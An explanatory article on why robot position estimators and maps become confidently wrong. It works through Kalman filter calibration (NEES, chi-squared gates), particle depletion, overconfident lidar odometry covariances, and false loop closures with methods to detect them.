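# Confident misperception in robots: how errors in a map or position estimate lead to collisions, and how they can be detected

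## What does a robot believe about its surroundings, and how does it act on that belief?

Confident misperception occurs when a robot's estimate of its position or surroundings is badly wrong but the uncertainty it reports is small. It can affect any machine that uses such estimates to move, such as a warehouse vehicle, a self-driving car, a drone or a vacuum cleaner. These machines cannot observe their own position or the positions of obstacles directly, so they infer both from noisy sensors. The software that chooses the next movement relies on the inferred values. If those values are wrong and the reported uncertainty is small, nothing prompts the software to slow the robot down or gather more sensor data.

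In robotics, a belief is a probability distribution over the possible states of the robot and its environment, given the commands and measurements so far. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), explains that a robot should keep a distribution and not just one best guess, so that a planner can avoid risky routes while the position is uncertain or pick movements that gather information. The benefit depends on how well the width of the distribution matches the size of the real errors.

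### One robot, one cycle

A wheeled robot carrying supplies along a hospital corridor might have wheel encoders, which count rotations, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The encoders might register 50 cm of travel while the lidar returns distances to the walls, the door frames and a parked trolley. An estimator uses these readings to compute the robot's pose, meaning its position and orientation. On a flat floor, a pose is three numbers, two for position and one for heading. The pose is usually part of a larger state estimate. For example, the navigation filter of PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, also estimates velocity and the biases of the drone's gyroscopes.

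Mapping software then uses the pose to place the lidar distances in a common frame of reference and updates the map. A planner searches the map for a path clear of obstacles. A controller converts the path into wheel speeds, the robot moves, and the sensors return new readings.

Real systems run these steps at different rates. In Gammelli and colleagues' example of a four-rotor drone, the flight controller runs about 200 times a second and the planner 10 times, while the 3D map updates only twice. At 5 metres per second, such a drone covers 2.5 metres between map updates. Some newer robots replace much of the chain with a neural network that turns camera images directly into actions. According to the textbook, such a robot must still perform the same functions to some degree, though it may have no separate pose or map that an engineer can inspect.

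### Keeping track of the pose

The simplest way to track a robot's pose is odometry, which adds up small measured movements, along with their errors. If every half-metre step has an independent random error of about 10 cm, the typical error after 50 metres is about 1 metre. A wheel slightly smaller than its specification causes a larger error over long distances, because the error is always in the same direction.

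Open Robotics' *rep 0105*, a convention for robots that run the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS), states that a pose from odometry changes smoothly but can drift without bound. The convention pairs it with a second pose, measured against a map. A question on the ROS users' forum, *why map frame isn't continuous*, quotes the convention's description of this second pose, which should not drift much but can jump whenever new sensor data correct it.

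A robot in a new building has no map to correct its odometry against, so it has to build one while using it. This is called simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. In *SLAM Handbook*, Carlone, Kim and colleagues trace the term to Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard in 1995. The problem is circular because the robot needs its pose to place a wall in the map and needs the wall to correct its pose.

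Loop closure gives the strongest correction. Suppose the hospital robot drives once around the ward and returns to its starting door, but odometry puts it 1.5 metres away. If the software recognizes the door, it can add the constraint that the two places are the same and spread the 1.5-metre correction along the whole route. A false recognition distorts the map just as strongly. Gammelli and colleagues note that designers therefore often prefer to miss some true loop closures rather than accept false ones.

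### The Kalman filter in numbers

The Kalman filter is a standard tool for merging odometry with other measurements. It keeps a best estimate and a covariance, a matrix that estimates how large the errors in that best estimate are likely to be. In one dimension the covariance is a single number, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

The following figures extend a hallway example from the same textbook. The robot's estimated position along the corridor is 2.00 m, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. It receives a command to drive 50 cm forward, and wheel slip adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

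The predict step moves the estimate to 2.50 m. It also makes the estimate less certain, because the variances add to 25 + 100 = 125 cm², a standard deviation of 11.2 cm.

The update step corrects the prediction using the range sensor. The map has a door at 4.90 m, so from 2.50 m the sensor should read 2.40 m, but it reads 2.30 m. The difference between measurement and prediction, called the innovation, is −10 cm, which suggests that the robot is 10 cm further along than predicted. The sensor also has errors, with a standard deviation of 5 cm (a variance of 25 cm²), so the filter applies only part of the correction. This fraction, the Kalman gain, is 125 / (125 + 25), or 0.83, where 125 cm² is the prediction's variance. The estimate moves to 2.58 m, and its variance falls to (1 − 0.83) × 125, or about 21 cm². The standard deviation is now 4.6 cm, smaller than that of either the prediction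 or the sensor alone.

The covariance is a prediction about errors. If the filter's assumptions hold, the true position lies within 4.6 cm of the estimate about 68% of the time, and within 9.1 cm about 95% of the time. But the filter does not use the innovation to calculate the variance. If the reading had missed the prediction by a metre and the filter had accepted it, the reported standard deviation would still have been 4.6 cm. That figure depends on the noise levels an engineer entered beforehand and on the number and kind of measurements. If those noise levels are too low, the update does not correct them.

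When a robot estimates several quantities, the covariance matrix also describes the directions in which the estimate is more or less certain. In a long, bare corridor, the walls fix the robot's sideways position well and its lengthwise position badly, so the region of likely positions is a thin ellipse along the corridor. The matrix also records which errors tend to occur together. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, written for users of another open-source autopilot, explains that this allows a satellite position fix to correct velocity, tilt and gyroscope bias as well as position. A faulty fix can corrupt all of them through the same correlations.

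### Rejecting a measurement

Most filters test a measurement before using it by dividing the squared innovation by its expected variance, which in the corridor is 125 + 25 = 150 cm². The 10 cm innovation scores 100 / 150, or 0.67. If the filter's model is right, these scores follow a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on how many numbers the measurement contains. For a single number, 99% of valid readings score below 6.63. A chi-squared gate set at that value accepts innovations of up to about 32 cm in this example and discards the rest. For a radar that measures both distance and bearing, Gammelli and colleagues give the corresponding threshold as 9.21.

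ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes the test ratio that a drone logs for each sensor. The filter uses a measurement if its ratio is below 1 and rejects it if the ratio is above 1. With good sensors, the ratio typically stays below 0.3 in flight.

The gate keeps out stray readings, but its width depends on the covariance that the filter reports. If the corridor robot's reported standard deviation before the update were 1 cm instead of 11.2 cm, the gate would shrink to 13 cm. If the robot were then 20 cm from its estimated position, the filter would discard an accurate reading that could have corrected the estimate.

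### Checking the reported uncertainty

Calibration here means the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error, not the measurement of a camera's lens and mounting. For a filter, the usual measure is the normalized estimation error squared (NEES), which is the squared error divided by the variance that the filter reported. If the filter reports a standard deviation of 2 cm, an error of 2 cm gives a NEES of 1. If it reports 2 mm, the same error gives a NEES of 100. An error of 2 metres with a reported standard deviation of 2 metres also gives a NEES of 1, because NEES measures how well the reported uncertainty matches the error, not how large the error is. As *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) points out, the more familiar root-mean-square error cannot measure calibration because it ignores the reported uncertainty.

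For several quantities at once, the NEES is eᵀP⁻¹e, where e is the vector of errors and P is the covariance matrix. Its average for a well-calibrated filter equals the number of quantities, which is 3 for a pose on a flat floor. Some papers, including *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties*, divide by that number so that the target is always 1. Readers comparing published figures need to check which convention was used, because an average of 3 for a flat-floor pose is ideal without the division but a sign of overconfidence with it.

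Even a perfectly calibrated one-dimensional filter produces a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, so a single high value is weak evidence of overconfidence. Researchers therefore average the values from many runs and compare the result with the chi-squared distribution, a test that *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes. With 50 independent runs and a three-number pose, a calibrated filter's average should fall between 2.36 and 3.72 in 95% of experiments. A higher average indicates overconfidence, while a lower one indicates excess caution, which causes needless stops and detours.

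Computing NEES requires the true state, which a robot at work does not have without an external tracking system. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018), a paper on tuning Kalman filters, describes the common solution, which is to run the filter many times in a detailed simulation where the true state is available. The normalized innovation from the gate uses only measurements and predictions, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes. A robot can therefore monitor it while working.

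### From pose to map

A robot needs more than a good pose estimate to avoid collisions. Many SLAM systems store only scattered landmarks, such as distinctive corners in camera images. These can locate a camera very precisely, but *Advances in Inference and Representation for Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2021) notes that they are not immediately convenient for planning collision-free paths. For that purpose, many robots use an occupancy map, which divides space into cells and stores the estimated probability that each one is occupied.

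A cell typically starts with a 50% probability of being occupied. The software raises the probability when a laser beam ends in the cell and lowers it when a beam passes through. If each hit multiplies the odds of occupancy by 7/3, one hit raises the probability from 50% to 70%, and three hits raise it to 93%. This arithmetic treats the readings as independent and the robot's pose estimate as correct. If the pose estimate is off by 40 cm, three hits on the trolley still produce 93%, but in a cell 40 cm from the trolley's real position.

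*OMU* (2022), which presents a chip for building occupancy maps, stresses that collision checking needs a map that can represent unknown space, meaning cells that no beam has reached. The designer chooses how the planner treats these cells. *Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments with Sparse Bayesian Kernel-based Occupancy Mapping* (2020) assumes that unobserved regions are free, which lets a robot plan towards a goal it has not yet seen and revise the path as scans arrive. However, the planner then cannot distinguish missing data from confirmed open floor. It also enlarges every obstacle by the robot's radius so that it can treat the robot as a point.

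### Ways for a belief to be wrong

| Error | In the hospital corridor |
|---|---|
| Wrong pose | The map is right, but the robot stands 40 cm to the left of its estimate. |
| Displaced or distorted map | The trolley appears 40 cm from its true place, or a straight corridor appears bent. |
| Missing obstacle | Laser beams pass through a glass door, and the map shows open floor there. |
| Invented free space | The planner treats the area behind a cupboard as clear, though no beam has reached it. |
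| Outdated map | The map was right this morning, and since then a nurse has parked a bed against the wall. |

One error can cause another. A wrong pose during mapping puts an obstacle in the wrong place on the map, which then biases later pose estimates in the same direction. Errors can also cancel. If the pose and the whole map are shifted by the same 2 metres, every distance between robot and wall is still correct. The pose covariance covers only the first row of the table, so a filter's uncertainty about the robot's position can be perfectly calibrated while the glass door is missing from the map.

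The harm a position error can do depends heavily on whether the robot's reported uncertainty reflects it. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide approaches a doorway 1 metre wide, and its position estimate is off by 40 cm to one side. The doorway leaves a margin of 20 cm on each side. If the robot reports a standard deviation of 40 cm, its NEES (here, the squared error divided by the reported variance) is 1. The planner can calculate that the margin is too small and have the robot stop or scan again. If the robot reports a standard deviation of 2 cm, its NEES is 400. The margin then equals ten reported standard deviations, so the computed chance of contact is practically zero and the robot drives into the door frame.

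### Scoring an alarm

Because a robot's own uncertainty estimates can fail in this way, engineers also build monitors that try to detect errors by other means. A monitor usually outputs a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a monitor checks for errors at 1,000 moments of a drive, and the pose is badly wrong at 100 of them. If it raises 125 alarms and 80 are justified, its precision, the share of alarms that are justified, is 80/125, or 64%. Its recall, the share of failures it catches, is 80/100, or 80%. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but usually adds false alarms.

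ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the share of harmless moments that trigger an alarm. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

When failures are rarer, a monitor's precision drops sharply, even though its recall and ROC-AUC stay the same. The monitor above raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless moments. On a route where one moment in 1,000 is a failure, it would catch 80 of the 100 failures in 100,000 moments and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so its precision would be below 2%.

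## Why do position estimators report more certainty than their accuracy justifies?

A Kalman filter reduces its reported uncertainty with every measurement it accepts. The reduction is justified only if the measurement provides as much new information as the filter's model assumes. When it provides less, the covariance becomes too small for the real errors, and researchers call the filter inconsistent. Several mechanisms can make the variance too small, some by a factor of a few and others by a factor of millions.

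### Information that no sensor supplied

The corridor robot measured distance along a straight line, where the Kalman filter's formulas are exact. A robot that turns needs sines and cosines to convert its readings into map positions. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) replaces each of these curves with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate, a step called linearization. The line should touch the curve at the true state, but only the estimate is available.

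In *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (2001), Julier and Uhlmann showed the consequences with a simulated vehicle that never moves. The estimate of its heading starts with a standard deviation of 5°. The vehicle maps a beacon about 120 m away, then repeatedly measures the beacon's distance and direction. These readings give no information about the vehicle's heading on the map, because they would stay the same if the vehicle and the beacon rotated together. The reported heading variance should stay constant, but in the simulation it fell below 6% of its initial value, a standard deviation of about 1.2°.

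The false information comes from a mismatch between linearizations made at different times. If the heading is wrong by 1° when the filter first maps the beacon, the beacon is placed 2.1 m too far to one side. The filter records this link as a shift at right angles to the line of sight, which leaves the distance unchanged. If a later noisy reading turns the estimated line of sight by 1°, the recorded shift is no longer at right angles to it. The filter then computes that a 1° heading error would change the distance by 3.7 cm, when in reality the distance would not change. From then on, the filter treats every distance reading as weak evidence about the heading.

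Julier and Uhlmann proved that higher noise settings cannot prevent this overconfidence. They also simulated a moving vehicle with five beacons. Its position estimate looked well calibrated for 3,000 time steps but was visibly overconfident before step 5,000. Most experiments published at the time covered only a few hundred steps, and the few long ones used a compass, which supplies the missing heading and hides much of the problem.

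Later studies confirmed that heading uncertainty is the main problem. Bailey and colleagues found that maps become inconsistent once it exceeds one or two degrees, according to *Improvement of Robot's Simultaneous Localization and Mapping Using an Effective Transformation* (Bahreinian, Palhang and colleagues, 2026). In *Improving EKF-SLAM Consistency*, Castellanos and colleagues limited the uncertainty by building a series of small local maps centred on the robot.

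In *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM* (2008), Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis gave a general explanation for this overconfidence. Relative readings stay the same if the robot and map shift together along either of two axes or rotate together, so the filter should gain no information from them about these shifts or the rotation. The standard filter's linearized equations meet this requirement only for the shifts, so the filter gains "spurious information" about the rotation.

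Their repair always linearizes at the first estimate of each landmark and pose, even though newer estimates are more accurate. In 100 simulated runs of ten laps each around a circular route, the average NEES of the pose fell from 12.79 to 3.68, against a target of 3. The position error also fell, from 0.98 m to 0.70 m.

*An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* keeps the newest estimates and redefines the error instead. It subtracts the part of each landmark's error that the heading error explains. A joint rotation of the robot and map is then represented the same way at every estimate, and the authors prove that the filter's information about this rotation never grows. *Affine EKF* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a linearization to preserve the uninformative directions.

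### Particles that all agree

A particle filter avoids linearizing the robot's motion. It represents the belief with many sample states, called particles, and weights each one by how well it fits the readings. Gammelli and colleagues explain that in SLAM, each particle represents a whole path and has its own estimate of the map. The filter can therefore track two competing routes at once. The danger comes from resampling, which copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights.

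Suppose a particle filter has 50 particles in each of two identical hospital corridors. The readings fit both corridors equally well, so the correct probability of each stays at 50%. If every round of resampling draws 100 new particles at random from the old ones, the split drifts by chance, and after about 140 rounds on average, one corridor has no particles left. The filter then reports a single position with a small spread, although no reading favoured that corridor, and resampling cannot restore the lost alternative.

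*The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2025) treats particle depletion, in which resampling leaves few distinct particles, as the equivalent of an overconfident covariance. Depletion happens faster when most new particles land where the next reading makes them unlikely. Most weights then become insignificant, so resampling copies only a few particles, as *A Neuro-Fuzzy Multi Swarm FastSLAM Framework* (2010) describes. FastSLAM 2.0 reduces this risk by using the latest reading to decide where to place new particles. GMapping does the same, and also resamples only when the weights have become uneven.

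### Shared errors and absorbed biases

Averaging reduces random errors but not errors shared by every reading. Suppose a robot takes 100 lidar readings of a wall, each with a random error of 3 cm. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.3 cm. But if the lidar sits 2 cm from the mounting position entered in the software, every reading contains the same 2 cm error. A filter that reports a standard deviation of 0.3 cm then has a NEES of about 44. With 10,000 readings, the reported standard deviation falls to 0.03 cm and the NEES rises to about 4,400, so extra data make the overconfidence worse.

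Many filters also estimate sensor biases, such as a gyroscope's constant false rotation, and these estimates can absorb errors from elsewhere. Suppose a distorted map makes each scan fit best if the robot has turned slightly more than it really has. The filter can account for the extra turn by changing its estimate of the gyroscope's bias by 0.1° per second. Prediction and scan then agree, so the innovation is small and the chi-squared gate accepts the reading. If the robot later enters an area where the scans no longer constrain its heading, the wrong bias estimate adds 6° of heading error per minute.

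Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process in drones in *Consistent and Efficient MSCKF-based LiDAR-Inertial Odometry*. They propose that overconfident filters force new scans onto a misaligned map, which produces false attitude corrections and keeps the estimated gyroscope bias from settling at its true value. They report no separate measurement of the bias.

### A map treated as exact

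Zhu and colleagues mainly study lidar-inertial odometry, which combines a lidar with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor for acceleration and rotation. Popular filters of this type, such as Fast-LIO2, match each scan to a map built from earlier scans. They treat that map as fixed and exact to save computation. However, the filter placed the earlier scans using its own pose estimates, so the map contains the errors in those estimates. When a new scan fits the map at a pose with the same error, the filter counts the match as new evidence.

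Zhu and colleagues compared such filters with one that keeps no global map and only relates recent scans to each other. In 20 simulated runs of 182 m, their map-free filter and a map-based one called VoxelMap had the same position error, 0.22% of the distance travelled. The average NEES was 6.7 for the map-free filter, close to the target of 6, and more than one million for VoxelMap.

On six real drone flights, three map-based filters had an average NEES from about 5 million to over 10 billion. The map-free filter's average ranged from about 260 to 4,100, which is still far from calibrated. Over a large open square with few features, two of the map-based filters lost track completely and the third had a position error of 21% of the distance flown, compared with 1.1% for the map-free filter. But on each of the other five flights, at least one map-based filter was more accurate than the map-free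 one.

### Four lidar filters on 67 tracks

*You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, September 2026) is the broadest measurement of this overconfidence. It tests four lidar filters on 67 recorded tracks. Twelve are outdoor walks from the Oxford Spires dataset, with plenty of distinct geometry. The other 55 are from GEODE, a dataset of places that are hard for lidar, such as tunnels with few features. For each track, it computes an inflation factor, the number by which the reported covariance must be multiplied to bring the median NEES to its calibrated value of 2.37.

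| Estimator | Position error, Oxford Spires | Inflation factor, Oxford Spires | Position error, GEODE | Inflation factor, GEODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LIO2 | 0.09 m | 5,600 | 8.0 m | 2.2 million |
| Faster-LIO | 0.12 m | 14,000 | 1.9 m | 280,000 |
| Point-LIO | 0.23 m | 570 | 0.77 m | 1,600 |
| I2EKF-LO | 2.4 m | 6.7 million | 31 m | 23 million |
| GLIM (a smoother) | 0.17 m | 30 | – | – |

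The four filters' covariances are between two and seven orders of magnitude too small (all figures are medians over the tracks). The standard deviations are too small by the square root of that factor, about 75 for Fast-LIO2 on the Oxford tracks. The region that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never did. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, I2EKF-LO reported certainty to within centimetres when its estimate was off by kilometres.

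Difficult surroundings do not explain the high NEES values. Each filter's position error exceeded 5 m on at least 21 of the 55 GEODE tracks, but its median NEES on the other tracks was still in the thousands or higher. The measured geometric ambiguity of each scan explained at most 1.4% of the variation in NEES.

Errors in the reference positions could exaggerate the mismatch, and neither dataset states how large they are. Allowing for the uncertainty of interpolating between reference positions lowered NEES by at most 12%, but errors in the underlying survey could not be included. On the other hand, each whole track was aligned with the reference before scoring, which favours the filters.

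### How 5,700 points become 0.7 millimetres

The authors traced the overconfidence to the update step. Information is the inverse of covariance, so more information means a smaller reported error. Each lidar point that the filter matches to a flat surface adds information in the direction at right angles to that surface. If nᵢ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and σ² is the noise variance in the filter's settings, a scan of N points adds

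J = (1/σ²) Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ.

The diagonal entries of each matrix nᵢnᵢᵀ sum to 1, so those of J sum to N/σ², which is the total information the filter counts from the scan.

On one Oxford track, Fast-LIO2's settings implied a standard deviation of 0.7 mm per axis, but the track was accurate only to about 6 cm. Fast-LIO2 matched about 5,700 points per scan, with the noise variance of each point measurement, σ², set to 0.001 m². Dividing 5,700 by 0.001 gives a total information of 5.7 million per square metre, or 1.9 million per axis if it is spread evenly over three axes. The variance per axis is the inverse of 1.9 million, and its square root is the 0.7 mm standard deviation.

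As in the corridor example, a poor fit moves the position estimate without changing how much information the estimator credits to that fit. To test whether the extra certainty was ever justified, Rønning and colleagues varied the noise setting and the number of points kept in 23 combinations of filter and track. In 22, NEES rose at the rate expected if the reported covariance shrank while the real errors stayed the same. In the other, the errors grew.

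Linearization error cannot be the main cause here, because it takes hundreds of updates to build up and these filters' estimates were far too certain after one. Independent sensor noise cannot explain the gap between reported uncertainty and actual error either. Closing that gap on the Oxford track would require setting the noise to 2 m per point, about 100 times the lidar's actual ranging error, or treating the 5,700 points as only one or two independent measurements.

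All points in a scan may share an error, from causes such as a wrong mounting position, a clock offset or a drifting map. One correction is to assume an unknown displacement common to all points in a scan, which limits how much information one scan can contribute. On one track, the reported variance was about 2,700 times too small, and applying the correction to a single update increased it only by a factor of 3. Applying it at every update could close the gap, but only with an assumed displacement of 1.1 m, whereas the innovations (the differences between actual and predicted measurements) showed a displacement of 4 mm.

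The paper concludes that the shared error builds up in the map rather than starting afresh with each scan. The error does not show up in the innovation, which compares the scan with that same map. As in Zhu and colleagues' account, the uncertainty these filters leave out is mainly uncertainty about the map.

GLIM, the smoother in the table, keeps a window of recent scans and re-estimates their poses together. Its inflation factor of 30 is far below those of the filters, but its 90% region contained the true position only 4% of the time. GLIM's noise settings differ from those of the filters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing. All four filters are based on the iterated error-state Kalman filter. The study evaluates position but not orientation.

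### A test without the true position

A robot at work has no reference track, but it can run two estimators on the same data and compare the results. If both are well calibrated and their errors are independent, the variance of the difference between their estimates equals the sum of the two reported variances. If the estimates differ by much more than that variance predicts, at least one of the estimators is overconfident.

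In one example, two estimators disagree by 2 cm at every scan, while one reports a variance of 1 mm² and the other 4 mm². The squared disagreement is 400 mm², which is 80 times the sum of the variances. For a single coordinate, the median of this ratio would be 0.455 if the variances were calibrated, so the inflation factor is 80 / 0.455, or about 176. If the reported variances were 100 and 400 mm², the same disagreement would give a factor of about 1.8.

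Disagreement between two position estimators is strong evidence that at least one is overconfident, provided that their errors do not tend to point in opposite directions. However, the estimators can agree and still both be overconfident. If they share a sensor or a calibration error, both can be wrong in the same way, and the shared error cancels when one position is subtracted from the other.

For pairs of the lidar filters on the Oxford tracks, the test gave factors of 180 to 330. In the pairs with Point-LIO, the condition on the errors did not fully hold on about half the tracks, but the factors stayed above 100 after correcting for this. The inflation measured against the reference was another 10 to 100 times higher, so the pairwise test detected the overconfidence but greatly understated it.

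### What accuracy scores leave out

An average error of 9 cm, like Fast-LIO2's on the Oxford tracks, gives no hint of the overconfidence, because accuracy scores ignore the covariance. Rønning and colleagues recommend strictly proper scoring rules instead. Under such a rule, an estimator gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution of its errors. One example is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the estimator assigned to the true position. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with error e and reported variance P, it is

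½ e²/P + ½ ln P + 0.92,

where lower is better. For an error of 2 cm, an estimator that reports a matching variance of 4 cm² scores 2.1, and one that reports 0.04 cm² scores 49. Excess caution also costs something, since a reported variance of 400 cm² would score 3.9. The energy score, another strictly proper rule, uses distances and gives 1.20 cm and 1.89 cm for the first two estimators. It separates them far less because it approaches the plain position error as the reported variance shrinks.

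Evaluations of position estimators can also understate the margin of error in their results, because errors at neighbouring scans are nearly the same. In an example with 1,000 scans and a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours, treating the scans as independent gives the average score a margin of ±0.06 cm, but the correct margin is ±0.83 cm.

Sansoni and Tosetti argue that years of scoring only accuracy have shaped the whole field. Early SLAM researchers kept a full covariance and plotted it as ellipses around the estimated positions. Lu and Milios then recast SLAM as optimizing a graph, in which each link between poses has a weight derived from a covariance. They conceded that the assumptions behind their covariances were "probably difficult to justify" but found them reasonable in practice. A popular library, g2o, later let users enter any weights they liked. In 2012, two influential benchmarks,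 TUM RGB-D and KITTI, made trajectory error the standard measure, and tests of the reported uncertainty became rare.

Their main quantitative evidence is a count of publications showing that the share mentioning uncertainty declined after 2010. The timing fits their argument but does not prove that benchmarks caused the decline. Julier and Uhlmann demonstrated the overconfidence in 2001, so benchmarks cannot have created it, but they may explain why so few researchers looked for it afterwards. Accurate covariances were also available, since a method called iSAM could recover them from a pose graph while the robot was running.

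### Covariances as tuning weights

Engineers who tune these systems reply that a covariance is a weight, and that a good weight is one that produces an accurate position. Mathematically, they are partly right. The corridor robot's Kalman gain was 125 / (125 + 25), or 0.83. If every variance were 100 times smaller, the gain would be 1.25 / (1.25 + 0.25), still 0.83. The position estimate would be the same, but the reported standard deviation would drop from 4.6 cm to 4.6 mm.

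Better calibration can reduce accuracy. *ALIVE-LIO* (2026) adds a neural network to a lidar filter to estimate velocity from the IMU. In one vehicle tunnel, the network's reported covariance was too small, but raising its scale factor from 0.01 to 1 increased the track error from 53 m to 148 m. In another tunnel, the covariance was too large, and reducing it increased the error from 8.7 m to 10.8 m. The network has no access to the filter's velocity estimate, so its covariance describes only part of the system, and correcting it may not make the filter more accurate.

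The reply fails when other software uses the covariance as a measure of error. In the corridor example, dividing all variances by 100 would shrink the chi-squared gate from 32 cm to 3.2 cm, and the filter would start rejecting good readings. An overconfident estimator also gets too much weight when its output is combined with another's. Suppose a robot merges a lidar position with a satellite fix that has a standard deviation of 2 cm. If the lidar filter reports a standard deviation of 0.7 mm, its position gets 99.9% of the weight, but it would get only 10% if the filter reported its real error of 6 cm.

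The correction that the covariance needs depends on the surroundings, so multiplying it by a fixed factor is not enough either. A factor of 5,600, which suits Fast-LIO2 on the Oxford tracks, would leave its variance about 400 times too small on the GEODE tracks.

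## How can one mistaken match make a whole map wrong?

A pose estimate can go badly wrong in one step if the software matches the current sensor readings to the wrong place on the map. The usual cause is perceptual aliasing, in which different places produce readings that look the same. *Kimera* (2019), which presents an open-source mapping library, gives the example of two identical rooms on different floors. In *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018) say that incorrect matches are arguably the main cause of SLAM failure.

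### A look-alike doorway

Suppose the hospital robot has driven down a long corridor. Its odometry estimate happens to be exactly right, but has a standard deviation of 2 m. The camera records a doorway, and the software matches it to an identical doorway 3 m further along. The match places the robot 3 m from its true position, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 m.

The match's chi-squared score is 3² / (2² + 0.1²) = 9 / 4.01 = 2.24. This is below the gate's 95% limit of 3.84, so the filter accepts the match. The estimate moves 2.99 m and its reported standard deviation drops to 0.10 m, so the error is now 30 times the reported standard deviation.

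The small reported error also prevents recovery. If the software later recognizes the correct doorway, that match scores about 450 and the filter rejects it.

With odometry accurate to 0.2 m, the look-alike would have scored 9 / 0.05 = 180, and the filter would have rejected it. But if the odometry had drifted by 3 m while its stated uncertainty was still 0.2 m, the correct doorway would have scored 180, and the filter would have rejected that instead.

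### How the error spreads

Many SLAM systems handle loop closures in a pose graph. Its nodes are the robot's past poses, and its edges are measurements of how one pose lies relative to another. Odometry links neighbouring poses, and loop closures link poses from different times. An optimizer then chooses all the poses together to minimize

Σ rₖ² / σₖ²,

where rₖ is the difference between a measured and an estimated relative pose, and σₖ is the standard deviation of that measurement.

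In the doorway example, the 2 m of odometry uncertainty could come from 100 steps with independent errors of 0.2 m each. The false match pulls the last pose 3 m along the corridor. The best fit stretches every step by 3 cm, which is only 0.15 standard deviations per step and looks like ordinary noise. Spreading the error this way gives a total chi-squared score of 2.24, compared with 225 if a single step absorbed all 3 m. The match had the same score of 2.24 at the gate, so a chi-squared test of the finished graph would also pass. The pose halfway along the route is now wrong by 1.5 m, as are the walls and trolleys that the robot mapped from there.

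*ROVER* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage in repetitive places by running two camera-based systems, ORB-SLAM2 and VINS-Fusion, with loop closing off, with it on, and with an extra check, also called ROVER, on each loop closure. The table gives the position error over the whole route.

| Recording | System | Loop closing off | Loop closing on | With ROVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse | ORB-SLAM2 | 0.56 m | 15.50 m | 0.56 m |
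| Simulated hotel | ORB-SLAM2 | 0.67 m | 2.17 m | 0.11 m |
| Four levels linked by escalators | VINS-Fusion | 1.14 m | 2.49 m | 1.00 m |
| Office building, several floors | VINS-Fusion | 0.48 m | 1.99 m | 0.40 m |

The warehouse robot never returned to a place it had visited, so every loop closure there was false. In the hotel, true loop closures cut the error by a factor of six once the check had removed the false ones. Switching loop closing off avoids false closures but also loses this improvement.

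A single error figure for the whole route can hide larger errors at some points. On the escalator recording, VINS-Fusion at times placed the camera on the wrong floor. At one checkpoint its error was 4.73 m with loop closing on and 0.94 m with it off. Later measurements partly corrected the trajectory, but a robot would already have acted on the wrong estimate.

### Screening matches before they enter the graph

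Most systems first retrieve images that resemble the current one, then verify each candidate geometrically by matching small features between the two images and counting how many fit a single camera movement. ORB-SLAM2 accepts a candidate with 40 such features by default. Identical doorways have the same features in the same arrangement, so this count can be high for the wrong place. In the office building that Yu and colleagues studied, a threshold that accepted 52% of the true matches also accepted 37% of the false ones. On KITTI, a standard driving dataset, a threshold that accepted 66% of the true matches accepted only 16% of the false ones.

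Better feature matching can make it harder to tell valid matches from invalid ones. According to *3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM* (2026), this happens with the neural networks DUSt3R and MASt3R because they confidently match images from almost any viewpoint. The paper therefore compares MASt3R's confidence in a loop closure with its confidence in matches used for odometry.

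*Sparse Optimization for Robust and Efficient Loop Closing* (2017) presents a method that declares a loop closure only if the match is globally unique, so it declares none when several earlier images fit. This prevents a false match only if the robot has already recorded more than one of the look-alikes. When the robot first reaches the second of two identical doorways, the first doorway is the only match, so the method can wrongly accept it.

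ROVER tests a candidate match by how much it changes the trajectory, without using appearance. It optimizes the pose graph with the candidate match included, aligns the new trajectory with the old one, and measures the average distance between them. A large change suggests a false match. With thresholds set to allow no false matches, ROVER accepted 85% of the true ones on average over five datasets, compared with 70% for the best appearance-based method. On the escalator recording, where odometry was noisy, it accepted 62%, slightly fewer than the best appearance-based method.

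In the doorway example, the false match stretches the route by 3 m, which leaves an average difference of about 0.86 m after alignment. That exceeds ROVER's indoor threshold of 0.5, so ROVER would reject the match. It would also reject a true loop closure that corrected 3 m of drift along the same corridor. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold becomes too strict as drift accumulates and propose adapting it to the odometry's uncertainty. This would require well-calibrated covariances, which many estimators do not provide.

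### Discounting matches that do not fit

Some false matches will pass any screening, so robust optimizers are designed to limit their effect. Under the ordinary squared penalty, a measurement that is ten times further off is penalized a hundred times as much, so a few bad loop closures can dominate the result. A truncated penalty stops growing at a limit c², so the optimizer in effect discards any measurement beyond that limit.

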